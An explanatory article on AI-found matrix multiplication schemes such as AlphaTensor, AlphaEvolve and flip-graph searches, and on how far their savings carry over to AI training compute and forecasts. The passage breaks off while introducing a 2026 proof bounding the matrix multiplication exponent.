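# AI-discovered speedups of matrix multiplication and their effect on training compute and AI forecasts

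## Matrix multiplication in AI training and the idea of effective compute

Matrix multiplication combines two rectangular tables of numbers into a third. Computers use it for graphics, weather simulation and data compression, and it makes up most of the arithmetic in training a large AI model. In 1969 Volker Strassen disproved mathematicians' long-held assumption that the schoolbook method was the most efficient, with a scheme that multiplies two 2×2 matrices using seven multiplications instead of eight. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, reported that an AI system had found better schemes for many other matrix sizes, and later AI systems have added more. A proof from autumn 2026 settled the related theoretical question of how fast the number of operations must grow as matrices become very large.

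If AI training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, faster matrix multiplication should make training faster, which should bring forward the dates in forecasts of AI progress. How much of the speedup carries over to training depends on how training uses matrix multiplication and on the chips that perform it.

### The matrix product and its cost

Take a matrix A with M rows and K columns, and a matrix B with K rows and N columns. Their product C has M rows and N columns. To get the entry in row i and column j of C, one multiplies each number in row i of A by the matching number in column j of B and adds up the results:

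C_ij = A_i1·B_1j + A_i2·B_2j + … + A_iK·B_Kj

Each entry of C takes K multiplications and K − 1 additions, or about 2K operations. C has M × N entries, so the whole product takes about **2MNK** operations. For two 2×2 matrices, the exact count is 12 and the formula gives 16, but in AI training K runs into the thousands and the relative difference is negligible. Engineers call the operation GEMM, for general matrix multiplication. A FLOP is a single floating-point addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second.

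Doubling M, N and K gives eight times as many operations on four times as many numbers. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model* on training language models, treats this as a large part of why AI designs rely so heavily on matrix products, because larger products make it easier to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy.

### Three products for every weight matrix

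A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several weight matrices, whose entries are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To apply a weight matrix W to a batch of M tokens, the chip stacks the tokens' lists as the rows of a matrix X and computes Y = XW, where X is M × K and W is K × N.

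*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six fully open models, which provide examples of real matrix sizes. The 32-billion-parameter model represents each token by 5,120 numbers. Each of its 64 layers has three large "feed-forward" matrices, measuring 5,120 × 26,624 or the reverse. Multiplying one training sequence of 8,192 tokens by one of these matrices takes 2 × 8,192 × 5,120 × 26,624 operations, or about 2.2 trillion. The feed-forward matrices hold about 26 billion of the model's parameters. Most of the rest belong to attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones.

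So far this is only the forward pass, in which the model produces a prediction. Training then measures the error of the prediction, the loss L, and works back through the layers to find how L would change with each parameter. Suppose this backward pass has reached the layer above and produced G, the derivative of L with respect to Y. Two more products follow, where the superscript T means that rows and columns change places:

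- ∂L/∂W = XᵀG, which shows how to adjust the weights;
- ∂L/∂X = GWᵀ, which the layer below needs as its own G.

The first backward product multiplies a K×M matrix by an M×N matrix, and the second multiplies an M×N matrix by an N×K matrix. Both involve the same three dimensions as the forward product, so each again takes 2MNK operations. The total for one weight matrix is 6MNK, with a third in the forward pass and two thirds in the backward pass. Using a fast scheme in the forward pass alone therefore affects only a third of this arithmetic.

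### The cost of a whole training run

W has K × N parameters and X has M tokens, so 6MNK amounts to six operations per parameter per token. Adding up over all weight matrices and all the training data gives the rule that nearly everyone in the field uses:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gets the same figure by counting one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, then tripling the total to include the backward pass. The derivation is not specific to text, and *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth observation data, repeats it for any dense layer.

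The K2 model with 32.2 billion parameters in its layers was pre-trained on 21.92 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 32.2 × 10⁹ × 21.92 × 10¹² ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer holds many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, the formula includes only the active parameters, which are the ones used to process a given token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes such a model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active.

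| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Pre-training tokens | Training compute by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 32B (dense) | 34.8 billion | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 37.4 billion | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 6.1 × 10²³ |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 379 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

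The largest K2 model thus took about half the pre-training compute of the dense one, although it has eleven times as many parameters. Its matrix products are also smaller. Each layer has 192 routed experts and uses eight for each token, so an expert receives on average one token in 24, and the expert matrices measure 6,144 × 1,792. Fast multiplication schemes help only on large matrices, so this trend in model design makes them less useful.

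The rule is approximate because it omits the products that attention forms between tokens, rather than between tokens and weights. For a model of typical proportions, How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of the omitted part to the counted part as T/(8D), where T is the sequence length and D is the length of a token's list. With T = 8,192 and D = 5,120, the omitted products add about a fifth. The two parts are equal at T = 8D, or around 41,000 tokens for this model. The K2 Team later trained on sequences of 512,000 tokens, but only for 0.3 trillion tokens. The final matrix, which turns a token's list into a score for every word in the vocabulary, adds about another 4%.

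A 20% error makes little difference to forecasters, who work with factors of two and ten. It is more important when estimating the effect of faster matrix multiplication, because Fawzi and colleagues measured gains of 10–20% from fast schemes tuned to particular chips, no larger than what the rule leaves out.

### What a training chip does quickly and slowly

AI training chips multiply matrices much faster than they do other arithmetic. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes Google's chip, the TPU, as a core that specialises in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. The core's matrix units are grids of 128 × 128 cells in most generations. As numbers move through the grid, each cell multiplies two of them, adds the result to a running sum and passes the sum to the next cell. A separate vector unit handles everything else, including the entry-by-entry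 addition of two matrices. In a core with four matrix units, those units perform 4 × 128 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 operations per clock cycle. The vector unit has 2,048 arithmetic units, so if each performs one operation per cycle, it is 64 times slower.

Nvidia's GPUs have much the same structure, according to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026). Tensor Cores multiply matrices, and general-purpose CUDA cores do pointwise operations.

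Both kinds of unit get their data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which lies outside the core and is slow by comparison. Google's TPU v5p has a peak rate of 459 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and can move 2.8 trillion bytes per second to or from HBM. At those rates, the 2.2-trillion-operation product from the K2 model takes 4.9 milliseconds of arithmetic. Moving its two inputs and its output takes about 0.3 milliseconds, and the chip can do that while the matrix units work. The product is therefore compute-bound, meaning that the arithmetic rate determines how long it takes.

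Adding two matrices, by contrast, is memory-bound. Each addition requires the chip to move three numbers, two in and one out, for a single operation. In the time it takes to move those six bytes, the matrix units could have done nearly a thousand operations, and a faster vector unit would not help. Whether computation or memory is the limit depends on the arithmetic intensity, the ratio of operations to data moved. The low intensity of addition is a problem for fast schemes, all of which use more additions to save multiplications. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicts whether a fast scheme will help from three properties of the chip: its rate for matrix products, its rate for additions and its memory bandwidth.

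The hardware sets limits on speed, and how close a matrix multiplication comes to them depends on the kernel, the low-level program that carries out one operation on the chip. A kernel cuts the matrices into tiles, assigns the tiles to processors and schedules the data transfers. Two kernels that do identical arithmetic can differ a good deal in speed. Zhu and colleagues give an example with 1,792 tiles on Nvidia's H20, which has 78 processors. Assigning the tiles one at a time takes 23 rounds, while assigning them in indivisible bundles of seven takes 28, about 22% more time for the same result. Chip makers' kernels for the standard method already run close to the hardware's peak, so Zhu and colleagues look for further gains in the multiplication scheme itself.

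A whole training run stays further from the peak than a single good kernel does. Utilisation is the share of the peak arithmetic rate that the run achieves. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives training compute as the number of chips times the actual FLOP/s per chip times the duration, and from that it follows that

duration = training compute ÷ (chips × peak rate × utilisation)

A full pod of 8,960 TPU v5p chips running at its peak rate would take 12 days to perform the 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations used to train the dense K2 model. (The K2 Team used Nvidia H200s.) At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the run would take 30 days. Part of the difference comes from memory-bound steps, and part from chips waiting for one another. The K2 Team split the weight matrices of its largest model across eight GPUs, which then have to exchange results inside every layer. To save memory, that run also recomputed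 some intermediate values during the backward pass. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule does not count this extra work.

Fast schemes make operations harder to count. To keep speeds comparable, Zhu and colleagues credit every kernel with the standard 2MNK operations, even if it performs fewer. A fast scheme's reported speed can therefore exceed the chip's theoretical peak. Under this convention, using a fast scheme does not change a model's training compute, and the saving appears as more operations per second.

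### Effective compute

Raw training compute is a poor guide to how capable models from different years are relative to each other. Developers keep finding better architectures, data and training methods, so a newer model usually needs fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute times the "compute efficiency gain", the factor by which better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability. If today's methods need a quarter of the operations that a reference year's methods needed, a run of 10²⁵ operations today counts as 4 × 10²⁵ operations of effective compute.

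The same progress can also be measured as the extra capability gained from an unchanged budget, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates it both ways. The compute measure is attractive because it puts money, hardware and ideas on one scale. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, for example, forecasts when developers might train a transformative AI system. It uses investment and hardware prices to calculate the physical FLOP available each year, adjusts for algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP, and compares the result with an estimate of what such a system would require. Raw compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, but that figure leaves out algorithmic progress.

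Some evidence supports using the single scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) relates training compute to the length of the tasks a model can complete. On logarithmic scales, the relationship was roughly a straight line within both the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, with about the same slope in each. One would expect this if better algorithms shift the line without changing its slope. However, this evidence comes from only two families, and experiments on older architectures are evidence against a single scale.

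Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, let the efficiency factor vary with scale. They write it as f(C), meaning that the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match the old one's performance with C. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the type of network that transformers displaced. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one, and they extrapolated a factor of about 77 for the compute budgets of 2017. Multiplying the gains they measured for individual improvements gave a combined factor of 21.7, but the improvements together delivered only 7.9. An effective-compute figure therefore means little without the reference method and the scale.

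A faster matrix multiplication algorithm lets the same chips finish training sooner but, apart from rounding errors, leaves the model and how it learns essentially unchanged. It differs in this way from a better architecture, which gets more capability out of each operation. A forecaster can record the speedup either as more training compute per chip-hour or as an efficiency gain on the operations actually performed, but recording it as both would count the same saving twice.

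A new matrix multiplication scheme has to pass three steps before it changes an AI forecast. First, using fewer multiplications has to make a kernel faster despite the extra additions and memory traffic. Second, the faster kernel has to shorten the training run, which depends on how much of the run's time is spent on matrix products the kernel can handle. Third, the gain has to be large enough to matter alongside trends that already multiply effective compute several times over each year.

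## How AI systems found schemes with fewer multiplications

A fast scheme is a recipe for multiplying small matrices, such as 2×2 or 4×4, and a program applies it to large matrices by cutting them into blocks. Strassen's 1969 scheme multiplies 2×2 matrices, and most of the schemes that AI systems have found since 2022 are for larger ones.

### Strassen's seven products

Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, write the seven products of Strassen's 2×2 scheme as follows, with a, b and c for the entries of A, B and C:

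- p1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
- p2 = (a21 + a22) b11
- p3 = a11 (b12 − b22)
- p4 = a22 (b21 − b11)
- p5 = (a11 + a12) b22
- p6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
- p7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

The entries of the result are sums and differences of these products:

- c11 = p1 + p4 − p5 + p7
- c12 = p3 + p5
- c21 = p2 + p4
- c22 = p1 − p2 + p3 + p6

To check c11, multiply out the four products that it uses:

- p1 = a11·b11 + a11·b22 + a22·b11 + a22·b22
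- p4 = a22·b21 − a22·b11
- −p5 = −a11·b22 − a12·b22
- p7 = a12·b21 + a12·b22 − a22·b21 − a22·b22

Everything cancels except a11·b11 + a12·b21, which is the correct entry. However, Strassen's original scheme needs 18 additions and subtractions (ten to form the factors and eight to assemble the result), while the standard method needs four.

### From numbers to blocks

For single numbers, saving one multiplication isn't worth fourteen extra additions. The scheme is useful because a11, b22 and the other entries can also be matrices. The check above used only rules that also hold for matrices, and every product has the factor from A on the left and the factor from B on the right. That order matters because XY and YX usually differ when X and Y are matrices.

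To multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, Strassen's scheme cuts each into four 4,096 × 4,096 blocks. Multiplying two blocks takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, about 137 billion, while adding two blocks takes 4,096², about 17 million. One block multiplication therefore takes as many operations as 8,192 block additions. Strassen's scheme uses one fewer block multiplication than the standard method and only fourteen more block additions.

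Each of the seven block products is itself a matrix product, so a program can apply the scheme again to compute it. Two levels give a scheme for a 4×4 grid with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64, and three levels take 343 instead of 512. Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood (2026) state the general rule for such recursions in *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication*. The number of operations needed to multiply N×N matrices grows as a power of N. For a given grid, the number of multiplications R determines the exponent, and the number of additions affects only the constant factor.

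If the recursion runs down to single numbers, Strassen's original scheme takes 7N^2.807 − 6N² operations for N a power of two, and the standard method takes 2N³ − N². The standard method takes fewer operations at N = 512 (268 million against 281 million), but Strassen's scheme takes fewer at N = 1,024 (1.97 billion against 2.15 billion). Programmers normally stop the recursion after a level or two and multiply the remaining blocks with an ordinary kernel, which keeps the number of additions down.

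### The search as a sum of simple terms

Researchers describe the multiplication as a three-way array, or tensor, so that a computer can search for schemes. One direction of the array lists the entries of A, the second those of B and the third those of C. A cell contains 1 if the product of its A entry and its B entry is one of the terms added to get its C entry, and 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices, the array has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, and eight of them contain 1.

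A simple term, or rank-one tensor, is an array built from three lists of numbers, u, v and w. Its cell (i, j, k) contains u_i × v_j × w_k. Each multiplication in a scheme corresponds to one simple term. The list u gives the combination of A's entries to be multiplied, v gives the combination of B's entries to multiply it by, and w gives the outputs that receive the product and its sign in each.

For example, Strassen's p5 is the product of (a11 + a12) and b22, which enters c11 with a minus sign and c12 with a plus sign. In the order 11, 12, 21, 22, its lists are u = (1, 1, 0, 0), v = (0, 0, 0, 1) and w = (−1, 1, 0, 0). The term has four non-zero cells, but only the cell for a12·b22 in c12 contains 1 in the target array. p1, p3 and p7 each cancel one of the three unwanted cells.

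If R simple terms add up exactly to the target, they form a scheme with R multiplications, and every scheme that works on blocks comes from such a sum. R is the scheme's rank. The standard method is a sum of eight terms, each containing a single 1, and a better scheme is a sum with fewer terms.

This is a hard problem even for small grids. A 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications has 2,304 unknown coefficients, which must satisfy 4,096 equations at once, one per cell. For the 2×2 grid, Winograd and, separately, Hopcroft and Kerr proved in 1971 that six multiplications are not enough. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (Andreini, Bernardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the minimum for 3×3 is known only to lie between 19 and 23, and that the scheme with 23 dates from 1976. But a computer can easily check a proposed scheme by adding up the terms and comparing the cells,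 so an AI system can make any number of bad guesses without a wrong scheme being accepted.

### AlphaTensor: a game for one player

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search into a game:

1. The board at the start is the target tensor for some grid size.
2. In each move, the player writes down three lists u, v and w, with entries from a small set such as {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2}, and subtracts their simple term from the board.
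3. The game ends when every cell is zero or the player reaches a limit on the number of moves.
4. Each move costs one point. A player who runs out of moves also pays a penalty, an upper bound on the number of terms still missing.

Playing Strassen's seven terms clears the 2×2 board with a score of −7, while the standard method scores −8. The moves of any game that clears the board form a correct scheme. The game is difficult because most grids of interest allow more than 10¹² possible moves at each step, compared with hundreds in chess and Go.

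AlphaTensor plays this game with a method adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. A neural network takes in the current board and the last few moves. It samples promising next moves, gives each a probability, and estimates the remaining score, which is in effect an estimate of how many more terms the board needs.

Before each move, a tree search explores many continuations from the current board. It passes through positions it has already examined, favouring moves with a high estimated score, a high probability from the network and few earlier visits. When it reaches a new position, the network proposes moves and estimates the score, and the search uses that estimate to update the figures for every move on the path. After a fixed number of these explorations, the program picks a move based on how often the search visited each one. Only the best game counts, so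 Fawzi and colleagues used an optimistic estimate of the score instead of the average.

The network trains on finished games, learning to predict the moves that the search selected and the scores that followed. Fawzi and colleagues added a second source of data. Building a tensor from terms is much easier than splitting one into few terms, so they generated five million tensors from random terms and trained the network to recover the terms. Mixing the two sources worked much better than either alone, even though random tensors look quite different from the real targets. They also rewrote each target in about 100,000 alternative coordinate systems, because a short solution in any of them converts back to a short solution of the original problem. A single agent trained for a week on all grids with sides up to five, using 1,600 processes to play the games.

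In ordinary arithmetic, the agent found a scheme that multiplies a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix, written ⟨4,5,5⟩, using 76 multiplications instead of the previous record of 80. For ⟨3,4,5⟩, it found a scheme with 47 instead of 48. Fawzi and colleagues combined schemes for small matrices to improve the records for more than 70 matrix sizes, with dimensions up to 12.

For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's 49, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2. The only numbers in that arithmetic are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0, so an unwanted product cancels if it occurs an even number of times. In ordinary arithmetic the copies add up instead, so the scheme gives wrong answers and cannot be used to train AI models. AlphaTensor's best schemes for ordinary arithmetic only matched Strassen's 49, but it found more than 14,000 essentially different ones,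 where mathematicians had known one.

In a further experiment, Fawzi and colleagues added running time on a particular chip to the reward. The resulting schemes for 4×4 blocks had 49 multiplications, the same as Strassen's, so AlphaTensor's measured speedups do not come from using fewer multiplications.

### AlphaEvolve: evolving the search program

Fawzi and colleagues designed AlphaTensor for this one kind of problem. Its successor at Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve, is a general-purpose system in which large language models repeatedly edit a program and an automatic test scores each version (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). In the matrix multiplication work, the language models edited code that searched for schemes, rather than proposing schemes directly.

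The initial program used gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. It filled the lists of R terms with random numbers. Then it repeatedly added up the terms, computed the loss (the squared difference from the target, summed over all cells), and shifted each number slightly in the direction that lowered the loss. If the loss reached exactly zero with R below the record, the program had found a better scheme.

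A very small loss does not guarantee that an exact scheme is near. Andreini and colleagues ran this kind of search for 3×3 matrices. With 23 terms, the relative error fell to 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, the limit of the computer's precision, while the terms stayed moderate in size. With 22 terms, the error also kept falling, to 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, but only because increasingly large terms almost cancelled one another. The researchers take this as evidence that 23 is the minimum in real arithmetic, but do not claim a proof.

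AlphaEvolve improved the search program in a loop:

1. A controller picks a program from a database and puts it into a prompt, together with other earlier programs and their scores.
2. One of two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Gemini 2.0 Pro, proposes edits to the code.
3. An evaluator runs the edited program on several grid sizes from many random starting points. It rounds every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number, so that only exact schemes count.
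4. The program's score is the lowest R it reached for each size and the share of starting points that reached it. The controller stores program and score in the database.

The share of successful starts is useful because R rarely changes. A program that reaches 49 from half of its starting points is probably a better base for further edits than one that reaches it from only one, but a score based on R alone would rate them equally.

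Novikov and colleagues show one program that was improved through fifteen successive edits. The edits added random noise to the coefficients, to get the search out of dead ends, and penalties for large coefficients and for values far from a whole or half number. One of the stranger edits, called "hallucination loss", randomly replaced a fraction of the coefficients with noise when calculating the loss. The researchers had helped a little by asking in the prompt for solutions close to whole numbers and, for some grids, by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

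The evolved programs set new records for 14 of the 16 matrix sizes that Novikov and colleagues list, and tied the existing records for 3×3 and 5×5. The improvements ranged from 1.3% (75 to 74 multiplications for ⟨3,4,8⟩) to 4.5% (66 to 63 for ⟨3,4,7⟩). For 4×4, the count fell from 49 to 48, which Novikov and colleagues present as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in 56 years outside modulo-2 arithmetic.

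That claim needs two qualifications. Schemes with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they do not work on blocks, so they cannot speed up large matrices. Moran and colleagues also discuss a 48-multiplication scheme that Kaporin published in 2024, the year before AlphaEvolve. Like AlphaEvolve's, it uses complex numbers.

Google DeepMind's accompanying announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), also reports faster kernels for Google's own models, but these kernels use the same number of multiplications as before.

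### Getting rid of the complex numbers

A complex number is a pair of ordinary numbers, and multiplying two of them takes three or four ordinary multiplications. AI training uses ordinary numbers, so AlphaEvolve's scheme in its original form would need more multiplications there than Strassen's 49.

Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the complex numbers. They relied on an old identity. For any invertible matrices X, Y and Z,

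(X A Y⁻¹)(Y B Z⁻¹) = X (AB) Z⁻¹

One can therefore transform A and B, apply a scheme, and then undo the transformation. X, Y and Z only form fixed combinations of entries, so they change the coefficients in u, v and w but not R. To illustrate this, Dumas and colleagues turned Strassen's scheme into an equivalent one full of complex coefficients. They did the reverse for AlphaEvolve's scheme and for ⟨3,4,7⟩, finding X, Y and Z that make all the coefficients rational.

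They found these matrices by exploiting symmetries of the scheme and making educated guesses. Moran and colleagues replaced the guesswork with a procedure. It arranges the coefficients of each term as three small matrices O, P and Q. The transformation turns the product OPQ into X(OPQ)X⁻¹, so X has to make all R of these products rational at the same time, and similar conditions apply to Y and Z. Checking whether such an X exists mostly involves solving a system of linear equations. The procedure recovers the results of Dumas and colleagues and shows that Kaporin's scheme has no equivalent in real numbers. It also shows that AlphaEvolve's scheme has no version with whole-number coefficients, so the halves and quarters can't be eliminated.

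The rational scheme needs more additions than Strassen's. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gives an operation count for the rational scheme that corresponds to 230 block additions and scalings. Two levels of Strassen's original scheme use 198 additions of blocks of the same size. The rational scheme therefore uses one fewer block product but 32 more of these smaller operations, which reduces the total work on large blocks if all arithmetic operations take the same time. The more accurate version in the 2026 paper uses 284 block additions and scalings.

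The record for multiplying 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic is still 48 multiplications. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a scheme with 47 as an unsolved problem and describes 48 as unlikely to be the minimum.

### Random walks that compete with AI

Many of the other recent records come from a much simpler method, which Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer introduced soon after AlphaTensor. It starts from a correct scheme and makes small changes that keep it correct. Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search*, explain the basic change, a flip. It applies to any two terms that share a list. Writing a term as u⊗v⊗w,

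u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗v⊗(w + w′) + u⊗(v′ − v)⊗w′

Both sides are the same array, so the scheme stays correct after the flip. A flip usually leaves R unchanged, but if v and v′ are equal, the last term is zero and the scheme has one fewer multiplication. The "flip graph" is the network of all schemes for a grid, with links between those that are one flip apart. The search is a random walk through this graph. When the walk gets stuck, another move splits a term in two, which temporarily raises R and makes new flips possible.

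Most such searches run modulo 2, where the arithmetic is fastest. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) explains that researchers can then try to convert a result to whole numbers by Hensel lifting, which adjusts the coefficients so that the scheme also holds modulo 4, then modulo 8 and so on. The conversion sometimes fails, and AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices has no known counterpart in ordinary arithmetic.

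Flip-graph searches soon beat AlphaTensor's result for 5×5 modulo 2. Moosbauer and Poole later reduced 5×5 to 93 multiplications, which AlphaEvolve matched, and 6×6 to 153. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers, 2025) reports better results for about thirty matrix formats. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reports 79 more, from runs on a laptop and workstations. The longer runs each lasted a week and typically produced one to five improvements a day.

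Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) moved the walk onto a GPU, where it takes more than a billion steps per second (*GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$*). They lowered the modulo-2 record for 7×7 matrices from 248 multiplications to 245.

These random-walk programs use no machine learning or language models, so much of the progress since 2022 did not require AI. However, AlphaTensor's results did revive interest in the problem and provided a benchmark for the random-walk searches.

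### A matrix times its own transpose

Multiplying a matrix X by its own transpose Xᵀ can take less work than a general product because the result is symmetric, so nearly half of its entries are copies of others. John D. Cook's *Multiplying a matrix by its transpose* (2025) explains the older method, which divides X into a 2×2 grid of blocks. One off-diagonal block of the result needs two general block products, and the other is its transpose. The two diagonal blocks together need four products of a block with its own transpose, and the same method can be used for each of these.

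Let g be the number of multiplications needed to compute XXᵀ, as a fraction of the number needed for a general product by Strassen's scheme, which takes seven block products. Then 7g = 4g + 2, so g = 2/3.

*XXt Can Be Faster* (Rybin, Zhang and Luo, 2025) combined machine-learning search with combinatorial optimization to find a scheme for multiplying a matrix by its own transpose. It splits the matrix into a 4×4 grid and uses 26 general products and eight products of a matrix with its own transpose. The ratio g compares the number of multiplications needed for a product of this special kind with the number needed for a general product. Strassen's algorithm uses 49 block products to multiply two general 4×4 grids, so 49g = 8g + 26 and g = 26/41, or 0.634, about 5% below the older method's 2/3. Khoruzhii and colleagues then used flip graphs to find a scheme with 22 general products and twelve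 special ones, which lowers g to 22/37, or 0.595. That is 11% below the older method, a larger gain than any AI-found scheme in ordinary arithmetic has brought for general products.

Khoruzhii and colleagues point out that XXᵀ occurs in some recent optimizers, the procedures that turn derivatives into changes to a model's weights. These optimizers use Newton–Schulz iteration, which runs once per update, whereas the three products for each weight matrix process every token in the batch. For a feed-forward matrix of the 32-billion-parameter K2 model and an assumed batch of four million tokens, computing XXᵀ once by the standard method takes about 0.04% as many operations as those three products. Even if XXᵀ is computed several times per update, a faster scheme would save little.

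### How much the new schemes save

| Grid | Scheme | R | mkn | Saving against standard method | Best earlier R | Saving against best earlier | Saving per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨2,2,2⟩ | Strassen | 7 | 8 | 12.5% | 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| ⟨4,4,4⟩ | Strassen, two levels | 49 | 64 | 23.4% | 64 | 23.4% | 12.5% |
| ⟨3,4,5⟩ | AlphaTensor | 47 | 60 | 21.7% | 48 | 2.1% | 11.7% |
| ⟨4,5,5⟩ | AlphaTensor | 76 | 100 | 24.0% | 80 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
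| ⟨4,4,4⟩ | AlphaEvolve | 48 | 64 | 25.0% | 49 | 2.0% | 13.4% |
| ⟨3,4,6⟩ | AlphaEvolve | 54 | 72 | 25.0% | 56 | 3.6% | 13.1% |
| ⟨3,4,7⟩ | AlphaEvolve | 63 | 84 | 25.0% | 66 | 4.5% | 12.6% |
| ⟨4,4,4⟩, modulo 2 only | AlphaTensor | 47 | 64 | 26.6% | 49 | 4.1% | 14.3% |
| ⟨7,7,7⟩, modulo 2 only | Flip graph | 245 | 343 | 28.6% | 248 | 1.2% | 11.3% |

The saving against the standard method favors large grids, because a finer grid replaces several levels of recursion. The last column corrects for this by giving the average saving each time the blocks halve in size, calculated as 1 − (R/mkn)^(3/log₂ mkn). By that measure, AlphaTensor's two records in ordinary arithmetic save less than Strassen's scheme, and AlphaEvolve's 4×4 scheme saves about one percentage point more. The 6×6 scheme with 153 multiplications saves 29% against the standard method, but per halving it is marginally worse than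 Strassen's. Kauers and colleagues used it to do slightly better than Strassen's by merging some of its block products into larger ones.

The standard method multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 64 multiplications. Two levels of Strassen's 1969 scheme use 49, and AlphaEvolve's scheme, the best in ordinary arithmetic, uses 48, which is about 2% fewer. A developer whose kernels already use two levels of Strassen's scheme can therefore save at most 2% by switching to AlphaEvolve's. A developer who uses the standard method could save up to 25%, but up to 23.4% was already available from Strassen's scheme. Nvidia's cuBLAS library, the baseline for AlphaTensor's GPU timings, uses the standard method.

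## The proof that the exponent is 9/4, and why it does not speed up training

According to Quanta Magazine (2022), Strassen's discovery led to two lines of research. One is the search for better schemes for small grids, like those of AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve. The other is the study of how fast the number of operations must grow as n-by-n matrices become arbitrarily large. In autumn 2026, OpenAI settled the second question with two AI-generated proofs. The number of operations grows as n to the power 9/4, but the known algorithms that approach this rate save time only for matrices far too large for any computer to store.

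### The exponent and its history

Suppose an algorithm multiplies any two n×n matrices in at most C·n^τ operations, where C is a constant. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest τ that algorithms can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The standard method has τ = 3, so ω is at most 3. It is at least 2 because an algorithm has to produce all n² entries of the result.

If a scheme multiplies two n×n matrices using R multiplications, the exponent ω is at most log R / log n. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) traces this rule to Strassen's 1969 paper. Strassen's seven multiplications for 2×2 matrices give a bound of log 7 / log 2, or about 2.807, and AlphaEvolve's 48 for 4×4 matrices give about 2.792.

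Theorists had gone far below both figures decades earlier, as Pass (2026) outlines in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. They started from an identity that computes several products together, possibly with an error that vanishes as some parameter shrinks, and combined many copies of it to amplify the saving. Most later records came from refining one version of this approach, the laser method, and the gains became tiny. The record exponent was 2.37286 in 2022 and 2.371339 in 2025, and Dupont and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to reach 2.371177 in 2026. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) then lowered it to 2.371159. If the constant C had stayed the same, the progress since 2022 would have saved 1.5% of the operations at n = 8,192.

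The only known lower bound on ω was still 2, and many researchers expected ω to equal 2, according to Alman and Li (2026).

### OpenAI's upper bound

OpenAI's proof that ω ≤ 9/4 is dated 2 October 2026. The company published it four days later in a release of 722 AI-written manuscripts. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys the release. The proof starts from polynomial multiplication instead of using the laser method.

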